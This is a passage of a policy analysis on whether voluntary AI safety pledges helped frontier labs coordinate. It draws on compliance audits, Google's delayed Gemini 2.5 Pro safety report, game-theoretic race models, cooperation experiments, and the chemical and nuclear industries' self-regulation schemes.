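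Nearly all the companies kept the pledges that required little of them. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps promote the models, and fifteen listed uses they considered inappropriate. Fewer showed that they had kept the more demanding pledges. Eight companies showed that outsiders had tested their models, and seven showed that their own staff had. Five published safety evaluations, which can embarrass a company or delay a launch. All five had signed in July. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every danger listed in pledge 1.

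The scores broadly fit what we would expect if companies had mostly disclosed what was convenient, but cost doesn't explain all of them. None of the sixteen companies got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would have been cheap, and only Google and Inflection got the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

Access for government evaluators is the closest thing to a direct test of the pledges. The US AI Safety Institute did not exist when the first companies signed, so none of them could already have been giving it models. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements letting it examine their models for risks, even though this exposes unreleased work to outsiders and may delay a launch. If each lab had been waiting only for reassurance that its rivals would do the same, these agreements gave the others a good reason to follow, but by the end of 2024 none of the remaining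 fourteen had announced a similar one. Some may have shared models privately, but a secret arrangement cannot reassure a rival, so public agreements are the right ones to count when judging whether the pledges helped labs coordinate.

Even the tests that labs did run could be hasty, and Pledge 1 was too loose to rule this out. Transformer cites a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in May 2024, in one week, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe.

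Harris (2024) listed the White House pledges among the positive but insufficient steps. He told the Senate that restraint by one technology company creates an opening for a less responsible one. His example was Facebook, which in 2018 cut back on viral videos to make time on its platforms "time well spent", and then lost ground to TikTok. This case is stronger evidence against leading by example than against joint pledges, because TikTok had promised nothing. It does show why a lab might fear losing ground to companies outside the agreement.

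Evidence on companies that never signed is poor. No one seems to have applied the 30 indicators to them, or to have repeated the exercise with evidence from after 2024. The nearest substitute is the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, grades AI companies. In July 2026, three companies that had not signed in 2023 (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) failed, while Anthropic got a C+ and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These grades are consistent with signing being helpful, but xAI ranked above Meta, a signatory, in the previous edition. The index also covers much more than the 2023 pledges, and the signatories differed from the other companies in wealth, nationality and attitude to open models long before anyone signed.

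Other audits cover a later pledge to publish safety frameworks, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the twelve existing frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found many promises too vague for anyone to determine whether a company had kept them.

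### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report and said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Pledge 6 called for a report because, by Google's own account, the model was ahead of the "current industry frontier" on either reading of that phrase.

Nolan and Kahn wrote in *Fortune* on 9 April that the missing report appeared to violate the White House pledge and later promises to the G7 and at Seoul. Google had told them a week earlier that it had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, gave the news site TechCrunch another reason, as TIME later recounted. She said the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a model card, its usual summary of a model's tests and limits, when the model went into full production.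 Days before, Google had rolled out the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published its short *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after launching the model. In it, Google promised a detailed technical report once per model family, after general release, and separate reports on dangerous capabilities, with one "coming soon". The company told *Fortune* that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager". He suspected that Google had not finished its tests before the launch, or had adopted a new policy of holding back results until a model reached all users.

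On 28 April, Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific evaluations. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer report followed in late June. *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, complained that none of the reports up to then identified the testers or indicated whether any government had taken part.

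Google probably did not break the wording of the White House pledge. Pledge 6 has no deadline, and by the end of April Google had published roughly the kinds of results that the text asks for. Its distinction between an experiment and a release is a much weaker defense, since a product open to hundreds of millions of people is public by any ordinary meaning of the word, but Google didn't need it under the 2023 text. Google was more open to criticism over the Seoul promise to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks, because it had declined to answer that question when journalists asked.

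Whether or not the delay broke pledge 6, it matters for the coordination argument. Google published the report five weeks after launch, too late to warn the first users, and competitors could not tell from it whether Google had finished its safety work before launch.

### How rivals and officials reacted

The coverage in *Fortune* and TIME quotes academics, campaigners and parliamentarians, but no rival lab. The rivals were badly placed to complain, because their own reporting had similar gaps. OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool that February and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as Google's. In April, it declined to publish a report on GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's reasoning models were stronger. Meta's model card for Llama 4 had about as little detail as Google's first one. At the end of August, TIME noted that xAI,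 which had signed at Seoul but not at the White House, still had no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July.

These lapses look like the start of a race to the bottom on safety, and Bankston and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute blamed competition for them. The timing fits that explanation, but nobody has shown that Google published late because OpenAI did. Large companies also publish late for more ordinary reasons, and Google had no deadline.

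American officials do not appear in this episode, which is consistent with a prediction Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution made to FedScoop before Donald Trump returned to office, that companies would face less federal pressure to act in the public interest. In Britain, a member of parliament asked whether ministers would hold talks with Google about its compliance. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied on 2 July 2025 that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements", according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), a copy of the parliamentary record. She added that the AI Security Institute, the renamed British testing body, was in discussions with all the major developers. Five days later, according to the same source, she answered a more direct question about what assessment the government had made of Google's compliance over this model. She gave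 the same reply, offered no assessment, and welcomed a framework that Google had recently published.

On 29 August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter released by PauseAI. They asked the company to publish future safety reports on a fixed schedule, to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to name the outside testers. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, "including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). It now named three outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) to TIME and disclosed that the British institute had received the model only after its release.

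The pledges gave critics commitments to hold Google to, and five months of pressure got the company to disclose a few facts. It is less clear that the pressure sped up the reports, because Google had said from early April that more documents were coming. Google's penalty was bad publicity. A rival deciding how soon to publish its own report would have learned that three weeks of silence brings no official sanction.

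Google may have done better with Gemini 3. A parliamentary question in January 2026 referred to Google giving the British institute access to the model before deployment, which would roughly return the company to its practice with earlier Gemini models. The questioner asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister, Kanishka Narayan, declined to give "a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities. Those are ordinary reasons for a government to keep quiet, but the silence means that a lab that shares its model early can't learn from the institute whether its competitors are doing so too.

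## What game theory and experiments say about promises between rivals

Google faced no official penalty for its late report, and its rivals had no reliable way to learn who else was cutting corners. The two-lab table shows how much each problem matters. Each lab gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 4 and the careful lab gets 0.

### Adding a penalty

Suppose both labs promise to be careful, but neither loses anything by breaking its promise. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk. They don't change the payoffs, so rushing still earns a lab one more point whatever its rival does, and neither lab has a reason to believe the other's promise.

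Now suppose a lab that breaks its promise loses F points, perhaps because customers leave or a regulator fines it. Rushing then earns 4 − F points against a careful rival and 1 − F against one that rushes, while being careful still earns 3 and 0. Being careful is better in both cases if F is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, for example, a lab that rushes gets 2 instead of 3, or −1 instead of 0. The labs then don't need to trust each other, because each does better by being careful even if it expects the other to rush.

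The penalty has to be likely as well as large. If outsiders notice a breach with probability q, the expected penalty is qF, which has to exceed 1. A penalty of 4 that follows only one breach in five averages 0.8 per breach, which is too little. Vague wording reduces the expected penalty by lowering q.

A lab may still refuse to sign, since it gets 0 if its rival rushes anyway. A conditional pledge, which lapses once the rival defects, partly solves this problem. With a penalty of 2, the payoffs become:

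| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A is hasty** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If its rival is careful, a lab now does better by being careful too, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. If its rival rushes, the pledge has lapsed, so the lab faces no penalty for rushing and gets 1 by doing so instead of 0. This is the assurance game described earlier, where the two stable outcomes are both labs being careful and both labs rushing.

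The 50 per cent cutoff in the earlier example applies to a penalty of 2. With a penalty of F, a lab that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p gets 3p from care and (4 − F)p + (1 − p) from haste, so care is better when p is greater than 1/F. With a penalty of 4, the cutoff falls to 25 per cent. The escape clause makes the pledge safer to sign, but it requires each lab to trust its rival again. It also gives a lab that wants to rush a reason to claim that its rival rushed first.

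### Playing the game more than once

Labs release models year after year, so cheating now may hurt a lab later even without a formal penalty. Suppose the two labs play the original game repeatedly. Both are careful until one discovers that the other has cheated, and after that both rush. Let d be the weight a lab puts on the next round compared with the current one. If d is 0.9, a point next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point the round after that is worth 0.81.

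A lab that is always careful gets 3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d). A lab that cheats for k rounds before discovery gets 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round, for a total of (4 − 3dᵏ)/(1 − d). Being careful is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 3dᵏ, or dᵏ ≥ 1/3.

If the rival discovers the cheating after one round, d has to be at least 0.33. The minimum rises to about 0.58 if discovery takes two rounds and 0.76 if it takes four. If the rival never finds out, no value of d below 1 is high enough. The delay depends a lot on what the labs have promised. Journalists noticed Google's missing report within weeks, but a hasty internal test could stay secret for years.

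The weight d also depends on how likely another round is. If each round has a 30 per cent chance of being the last, d cannot exceed 0.7. A weight of 0.7 is enough to deter cheating that takes two rounds to discover, but not cheating that takes four.

A decisive final prize makes cooperation harder still. Suppose d is 0.9 and rivals take one round to discover cheating. A lab that cheats gains 1 point immediately and then gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, a loss equivalent to 18 points today. Now add a prize of 100 points for the first lab to reach some milestone, and suppose a round's head start raises the cheating lab's chance of winning it from 50 to 70 per cent. The head start adds 20 points to the expected gain from cheating, which at 21 points now exceeds the loss. Winning may also put a lab so far ahead that its rivals can no longer retaliate.

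The small number of leading labs makes coordination somewhat easier. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) argues that with few labs, each can identify possible partners and observe violations more easily. But two labs would still have to agree on how to share the gains, write a contract without first revealing their secrets, and set up ways to check on each other, all of which costs money.

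### A race with a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which only the final prize matters. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

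A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team with safety level s cuts it by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. The downside is extra risk in the races it would have won anyway, which is one race in n when there are n teams. The gain and the downside balance when s = μ/(en), though s can't exceed 1. Below that cap, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

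With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team that can see a close rival has more reason to cut corners on safety. When all capabilities are public and e is 1, the leading team sets its safety level equal to its lead. A team that is only 0.1 ahead therefore chooses a safety level of 0.1 and has a 90% chance of causing disaster.

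There are two exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters enough, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. When skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

Armstrong and colleagues' result is a problem for pledges that rely on openness, though they don't model promises. Askell and her co-authors recommended openness as a way to build trust. Rivals can learn from a report on a new model how careful its developer was, but they also learn how capable the model is. In the race Armstrong and colleagues model, information about capability makes everyone less safe. But secrecy can make agreements harder to reach, as they acknowledge in a footnote.

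### Sign, cheat or stay out

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds a pledge and a penalty to a similar race. Two developers compete for an average of 100 rounds. A careful developer pays a safety cost of 1 per round and moves at speed 1, while a hasty one pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. They divide an income of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. The winner also gets a prize of 10,000, but a hasty developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

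Suppose the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Averaged over the rounds, two careful developers get 51 each, and two that rush get about 31 each. If only one rushes, it gets about 61 and the careful one gets 0.6. These payoffs are larger than those in the two-lab table but rank in the same order, so this is also a prisoner's dilemma.

At these speeds, the dilemma occurs when the risk is between roughly 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range, rushing is better for both developers, and above it they tend to be careful without a pledge. Near the top of the range, a developer would rather match a careful rival than rush alone, which earns it only 38 at a risk of 75 per cent. Rushing is still the safer choice if it is unsure what the rival will do.

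Han and colleagues let developers follow any of five strategies:

| Signs the pledge? | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Yes | Is careful if the other also signs, otherwise rushes |
| Yes | Does the same, and also punishes a signatory that cheats |
| Yes | Rushes anyway |
| No | Is always careful |
| No | Always rushes |

The pledge takes effect only if both developers sign. Punishing a developer that breaks the pledge slows that developer down, but it also slows the punisher. The researchers simulated a population of 100 developers that tended to copy the most successful strategies, and calculated which strategies would become common.

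Pledges worked well when punishment slowed the cheat a lot and the punisher only a little. Developers that signed and punished cheats then dominated the lower part of the dilemma range. They slowed signatories that cheated and rushed against anyone who refused to sign, so refusing brought no easy victory. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Punishment by an outside institution gave similar results, though a weaker sanction worked less well.

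When risk was low, punishing everyone who rushed stopped developers from taking risks that were worthwhile in the model. The voluntary pledge avoided this problem because developers could openly decline to make it.

That advantage depends on who suffers from a disaster. In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk, so two developers rushing at a 30 per cent risk count as a good outcome. If the same disaster could kill members of the public, letting careless developers opt out would be much harder to defend.

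The sanctions are also severe. In the main example, punishment reduces a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half the speed of a careful developer. Real labs have no obvious way to do this to one another. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a cheat's reputation or using legal contracts, but the 2023 White House text was a poor basis for either. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives*, published in 2025, models companies choosing between technologies in a similar way. A third party arranges the commitments beforehand and can reward companies that keep them as well as punish those that don't.

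### Can rivals retaliate in time?

A shared safety minimum can help even when each company would prefer to do less on its own. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), one company builds a general model and another adapts it. In some cases, a minimum makes the product safer and leaves both companies better off, because each can count on the other's effort. But a weak minimum can lead the first company to invest less in safety than it would with no rule. The two companies are business partners, so this result may not carry over to competitors, but it is a reason to worry about pledges that ask for very little.

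Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is more pessimistic about pledges to slow down. In the model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. In the main scenario, the labs race through a critical period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. A rule binding all three would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6 per cent.

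If one lab alone slows to the common rule's pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for this research from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, but this reduction is only 27 per cent as large as the one from the common rule.

Gan also tested what happens if all three labs do more safety work without agreeing to slow down. When each raises the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe falls to about 54 per cent. The labs respond by racing faster, which offsets some of the gain. Under a common rule on speed, the same share would bring the chance down to 4 per cent. In this model, pledges about testing and security, like those of 2023, could reduce the danger without ending the race.

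The exact figures deserve little weight. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe is assumed to be 25 per cent instead, competition for the prize explains less of the difference between racing and following a common rule.

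Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But each lab in the model chooses one level of research for the whole period, so its rivals cannot respond if it cheats. This leaves out the retaliation that makes cooperation possible in a repeated game.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. When the leading company gets ahead of safety, it exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. A company's own progress increases its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress reduces them at rate β.

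The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing together is more profitable than moving at the pace of safety, and cooperation cannot last.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer stable, because a company gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not.
- Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, both companies would prefer that both pace, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone, because its rival might keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh do not model pledges, but a believable pledge should help most between the two cutoffs, because it could persuade each company to expect the better of two stable outcomes.

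The threat of retaliation can sustain pacing here. Each company keeps to the pace of safety as long as the other does, and races forever if the other stops doing so. When companies can hide their internal models, one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the period of secrecy is short enough, as with k in the repeated game.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who conclude that knowing a rival's capabilities increases the danger. But in a race that ends with one decisive win, a lab that sees a close rival has a reason to cut corners. If the labs expect to keep competing, they can use the same information to catch a cheat and respond. A pledge to be open about capabilities is therefore more useful the less the labs expect a single decisive win.

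### What people do with cheap talk

People cooperate after cheap talk much more than the payoff table predicts. Balliet's *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010) combined 45 results from experiments in which individuals could gain at their group's expense. Communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average person who could communicate cooperated more than about 84 per cent of those who could not.

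Face-to-face discussion increased cooperation by 1.21 standard deviations, but written messages increased it by only 0.46. A list of pledges on a government website is more like a written message, while regular meetings at the Frontier Model Forum are more like a discussion. Communication also helped more in larger groups, which is slightly discouraging for an industry with only a few leading labs.

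*Institutions and cooperation*, a later review of six decades of research, compared nine features of such games and found that communication and sanctions increased cooperation most. The payoff table predicts that sanctions will help, but not that communication will. Communication probably helps because people dislike breaking their word and care what others in the group think of them, and the table includes neither motive. Lab executives presumably share these feelings, but they also answer to investors, and if they leave, their successors inherit the company's promises.

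*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) reports an experiment closer to the situation of labs that make public pledges and then review one another's conduct. In it, 195 German students played in groups of five. Each student had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each group member €0.05. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 reduced the chance of this loss by two percentage points, to zero at 100 chips.

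Once a group had passed 50, each additional red chip a student contributed cost that student €1 and returned an expected €0.45 to them and €2.25 to the group of five as a whole. Each student therefore did best by keeping the chips, even though the group did best if everyone contributed everything.

The students first proposed a group target and pledged individual contributions, but neither was binding. They then contributed in two stages, seeing everyone's choices after each. In some groups, members also reviewed one another, giving grades on the German school scale from 1 to 6. The review came after the pledges, between the two stages or at the end.

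On average, students pledged less than their target required and contributed less than they had pledged. Groups with a review at the end contributed 19 per cent more than groups with no review, which reduced the average chance of the €20 loss from 84 to 62 per cent. This difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.112), and the earlier reviews had no clear effect on contributions. The final review came too late to influence anyone's choices, so any benefit must have come from students anticipating their grades.

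| Chips the group contributed | Groups | Average total pledged | Free riders per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or more | 11 | 91.4 | 0.09 |
| 51 to 74 | 22 | 84.6 | 0.41 |
| 50 or fewer | 6 | 74.5 | 1.66 |

Barrett and Dannenberg counted students as free riders if they gave five chips or fewer in the first stage. One or two free riders were usually enough to ruin a group's chances, partly because the other members then cut their own contributions. Because there are so few leading AI labs, one persistent defector could do similar damage.

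The experiment also offers some evidence that pledges change expectations. When the other members' average pledge was one chip higher, a student expected them to contribute about half a chip more each. When a student expected one more chip from each of the others, the student contributed about 0.77 chips more. The coordination argument depends on pledges raising expectations and expectations raising contributions, but both figures are correlations. Students who pledged a lot sometimes gave very little.

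All the groups made pledges, so the experiment tested the effect of reviews and cannot show what would have happened without pledges. The students could also see exactly what everyone had contributed, which competing labs rarely can.

### A technology race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed data from 338 online participants who played in pairs in a game explicitly about competing technology companies. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff.

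The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The leader won a prize of 100, much more than anyone could earn during the race, but risked losing everything if it had developed unsafely. Depending on the group, this risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent for a player that always chose the unsafe option.

The researchers expected people to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no significant difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The results fitted the standard version of the researchers' model poorly, because it favours an aggressive opening at 60 per cent and a careful one at 90. A version with more random behaviour fitted better.

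The other player's last move was a much better predictor. If a player had been careful and the race was level, the odds of choosing unsafe development were nearly twice as high after the opponent had chosen it. Players who fell behind also tended to take more risks, though the evidence for this was weaker and depended on how the data were analysed. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and the results do not establish cause and effect. But they fit the idea that people rush partly because their rivals do, which is the fear a believable pledge would address.

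Real races involve more than two labs. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to as many as five players, but with AI models instead of people. Adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recall the rules but had trouble tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence of how competing executives would behave.

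Fernández Domingos and Han did not let players communicate or make promises, and they recommend testing commitments and monitoring next. A useful experiment would let some players promise, before the first round, to develop safely, and would vary how many rounds pass before a rival can see whether they kept that promise.

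## Industry pledges in chemicals and nuclear power

In both the American chemical and nuclear power industries, companies jointly pledged to improve safety after an accident damaged the whole industry. Researchers have since measured what happened at their plants. The chemical companies' pledge resembled the 2023 White House AI commitments, with broad promises and no real penalty for breaking them. The nuclear utilities' pledge was backed by inspectors, an insurer and a regulator that could shut a plant.

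### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with the plant. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls showing that most Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived near a plant. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990.

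Canadian companies began a joint safety programme, Responsible Care, in 1985. The main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched its own version in 1988, and its members ratified it the next year. The association required all its members to sign up.

Members accepted ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, the use of products and relations with neighbours. They prescribed activities rather than results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, so a company could arguably comply by making a small cut in any kind of waste, even office paper.

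Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time of King and Lenox's study. Antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish one another. A board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association relied on embarrassment, and held thousands of meetings a year where companies that performed better could put pressure on those that performed worse.

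Outsiders had trouble checking even simple promises. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test in which a campaign group phoned 192 participating plants in 1992 with nine questions about their policies, which members had promised to make public. Only 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the group repeated the test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the required information.

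### What happened to pollution and accidents

King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. Members made up less than a tenth of the companies but owned about a third of the plants. They were larger and better known than the companies outside the programme, and dirtier than others in the same branch.

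After adjusting for such differences, King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 a year on a scale where companies' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. It was no longer significant when they controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that test was weak because few companies joined or left after 1990. They were more confident that the program had not helped than that it had done harm.

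The industry as a whole cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, companies outside Responsible Care increased their yearly rate of improvement by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 points for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have had more effect on non-members, perhaps by drawing critics' attention to them. They also mention the possibility that members had reported their emissions more fully from the start and so had fewer easy reductions left than the figures implied.

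Comparisons like this are difficult because companies choose whether to join. A company that expects trouble cutting its pollution may join for help, which makes the programme look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. One of their methods relied on the fact that a company normally enrols all its plants at once. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure over a New Jersey plant might lead Dow to join, which would also enrol its Louisiana plant for reasons unrelated to pollution there.

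Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to roughly four years of that decline. King and Lenox had already suggested how a pledge could backfire in this way. If good and bad companies belong to the same programme, critics find it harder to tell them apart, and a bad company can make less effort to improve.

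The record on accidents is better than the record on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 per 100. One plausible reason accidents improved more is that an explosion damages the company's own plant, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on its neighbours. However, Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents between 1995 and 2010, and thought that the programme might have helped only at first or that other companies might have caught up.

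The association approved outside certification in 2002 and made it compulsory from 2005, with renewal every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members across 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

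In *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*, the American Chemistry Council still cites the audits as confirmation that companies meet the programme's requirements. The companies may well meet them, but the auditors certify management systems, and a company can have an excellent system for reducing waste without reducing it much. For AI labs, this means hiring auditors to check the 2023 pledges would achieve little unless the labs first made the pledges more specific.

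### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence" as well as obey the law, and that December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Officials' accounts in *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's history of the institute, describe each utility as having behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Rees argues that the utilities united against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities".

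By 2010, the institute was inspecting 66 sites, run by 26 utilities, every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team studied the site's data for two weeks, then spent two weeks at the plant, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies. The report took another week or two. The institute discouraged checklists because it wanted managers to look for problems instead of ticking boxes.

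It then gave each site a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a plant that received a 5 had to shut down. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. Jim von Suskil of the power company NRG Energy said that the executives were "really challenged by their peers" about what they had done and how they would improve (Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry*, 2010).

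The utilities' mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, charged higher premiums for sites with worse grades. It also required any utility that left the institute to arrange equivalent oversight, which none had ever tried to do.

The institute has no legal power over utilities, as the US General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, noted in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). That power belongs to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, describes as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC licenses reactors, does its own inspections and can order a plant to close.

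A chemical company that ignored its peers risked only embarrassment, but the utilities saw at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, that ignoring the institute could lead to a shutdown. Starting in December 1984, the institute's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. The institute found the response of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, inadequate and sent more inspectors and letters. Its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by the institute then condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

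The utilities and the NRC could see the institute's reports, but the public could not. The GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC had decided not to publish a safety notice because the institute had already warned the industry privately. The institute argued that publicity would make plant staff less candid, which is probably true. Confidential grades are enough to show utilities how careful their peers are, but the public has to trust that the arrangement works.

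### Did nuclear plants become safer?

American nuclear plants improved greatly. A typical reactor produced about 63 per cent of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91 per cent by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Automatic emergency shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six.

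These figures come from Jim Ellis, then head of the institute, and there is no comparison group because every utility belonged. Other things also changed after Three Mile Island. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in the NRC's safety regulation. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) links safer plants to the industry's loss of favourable political and regulatory treatment. Rees credits the institute with a large share of the improvement, and the Peach Bottom case supports him, but nobody can say how much safer the institute made the plants.

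### Why the nuclear arrangement had more force

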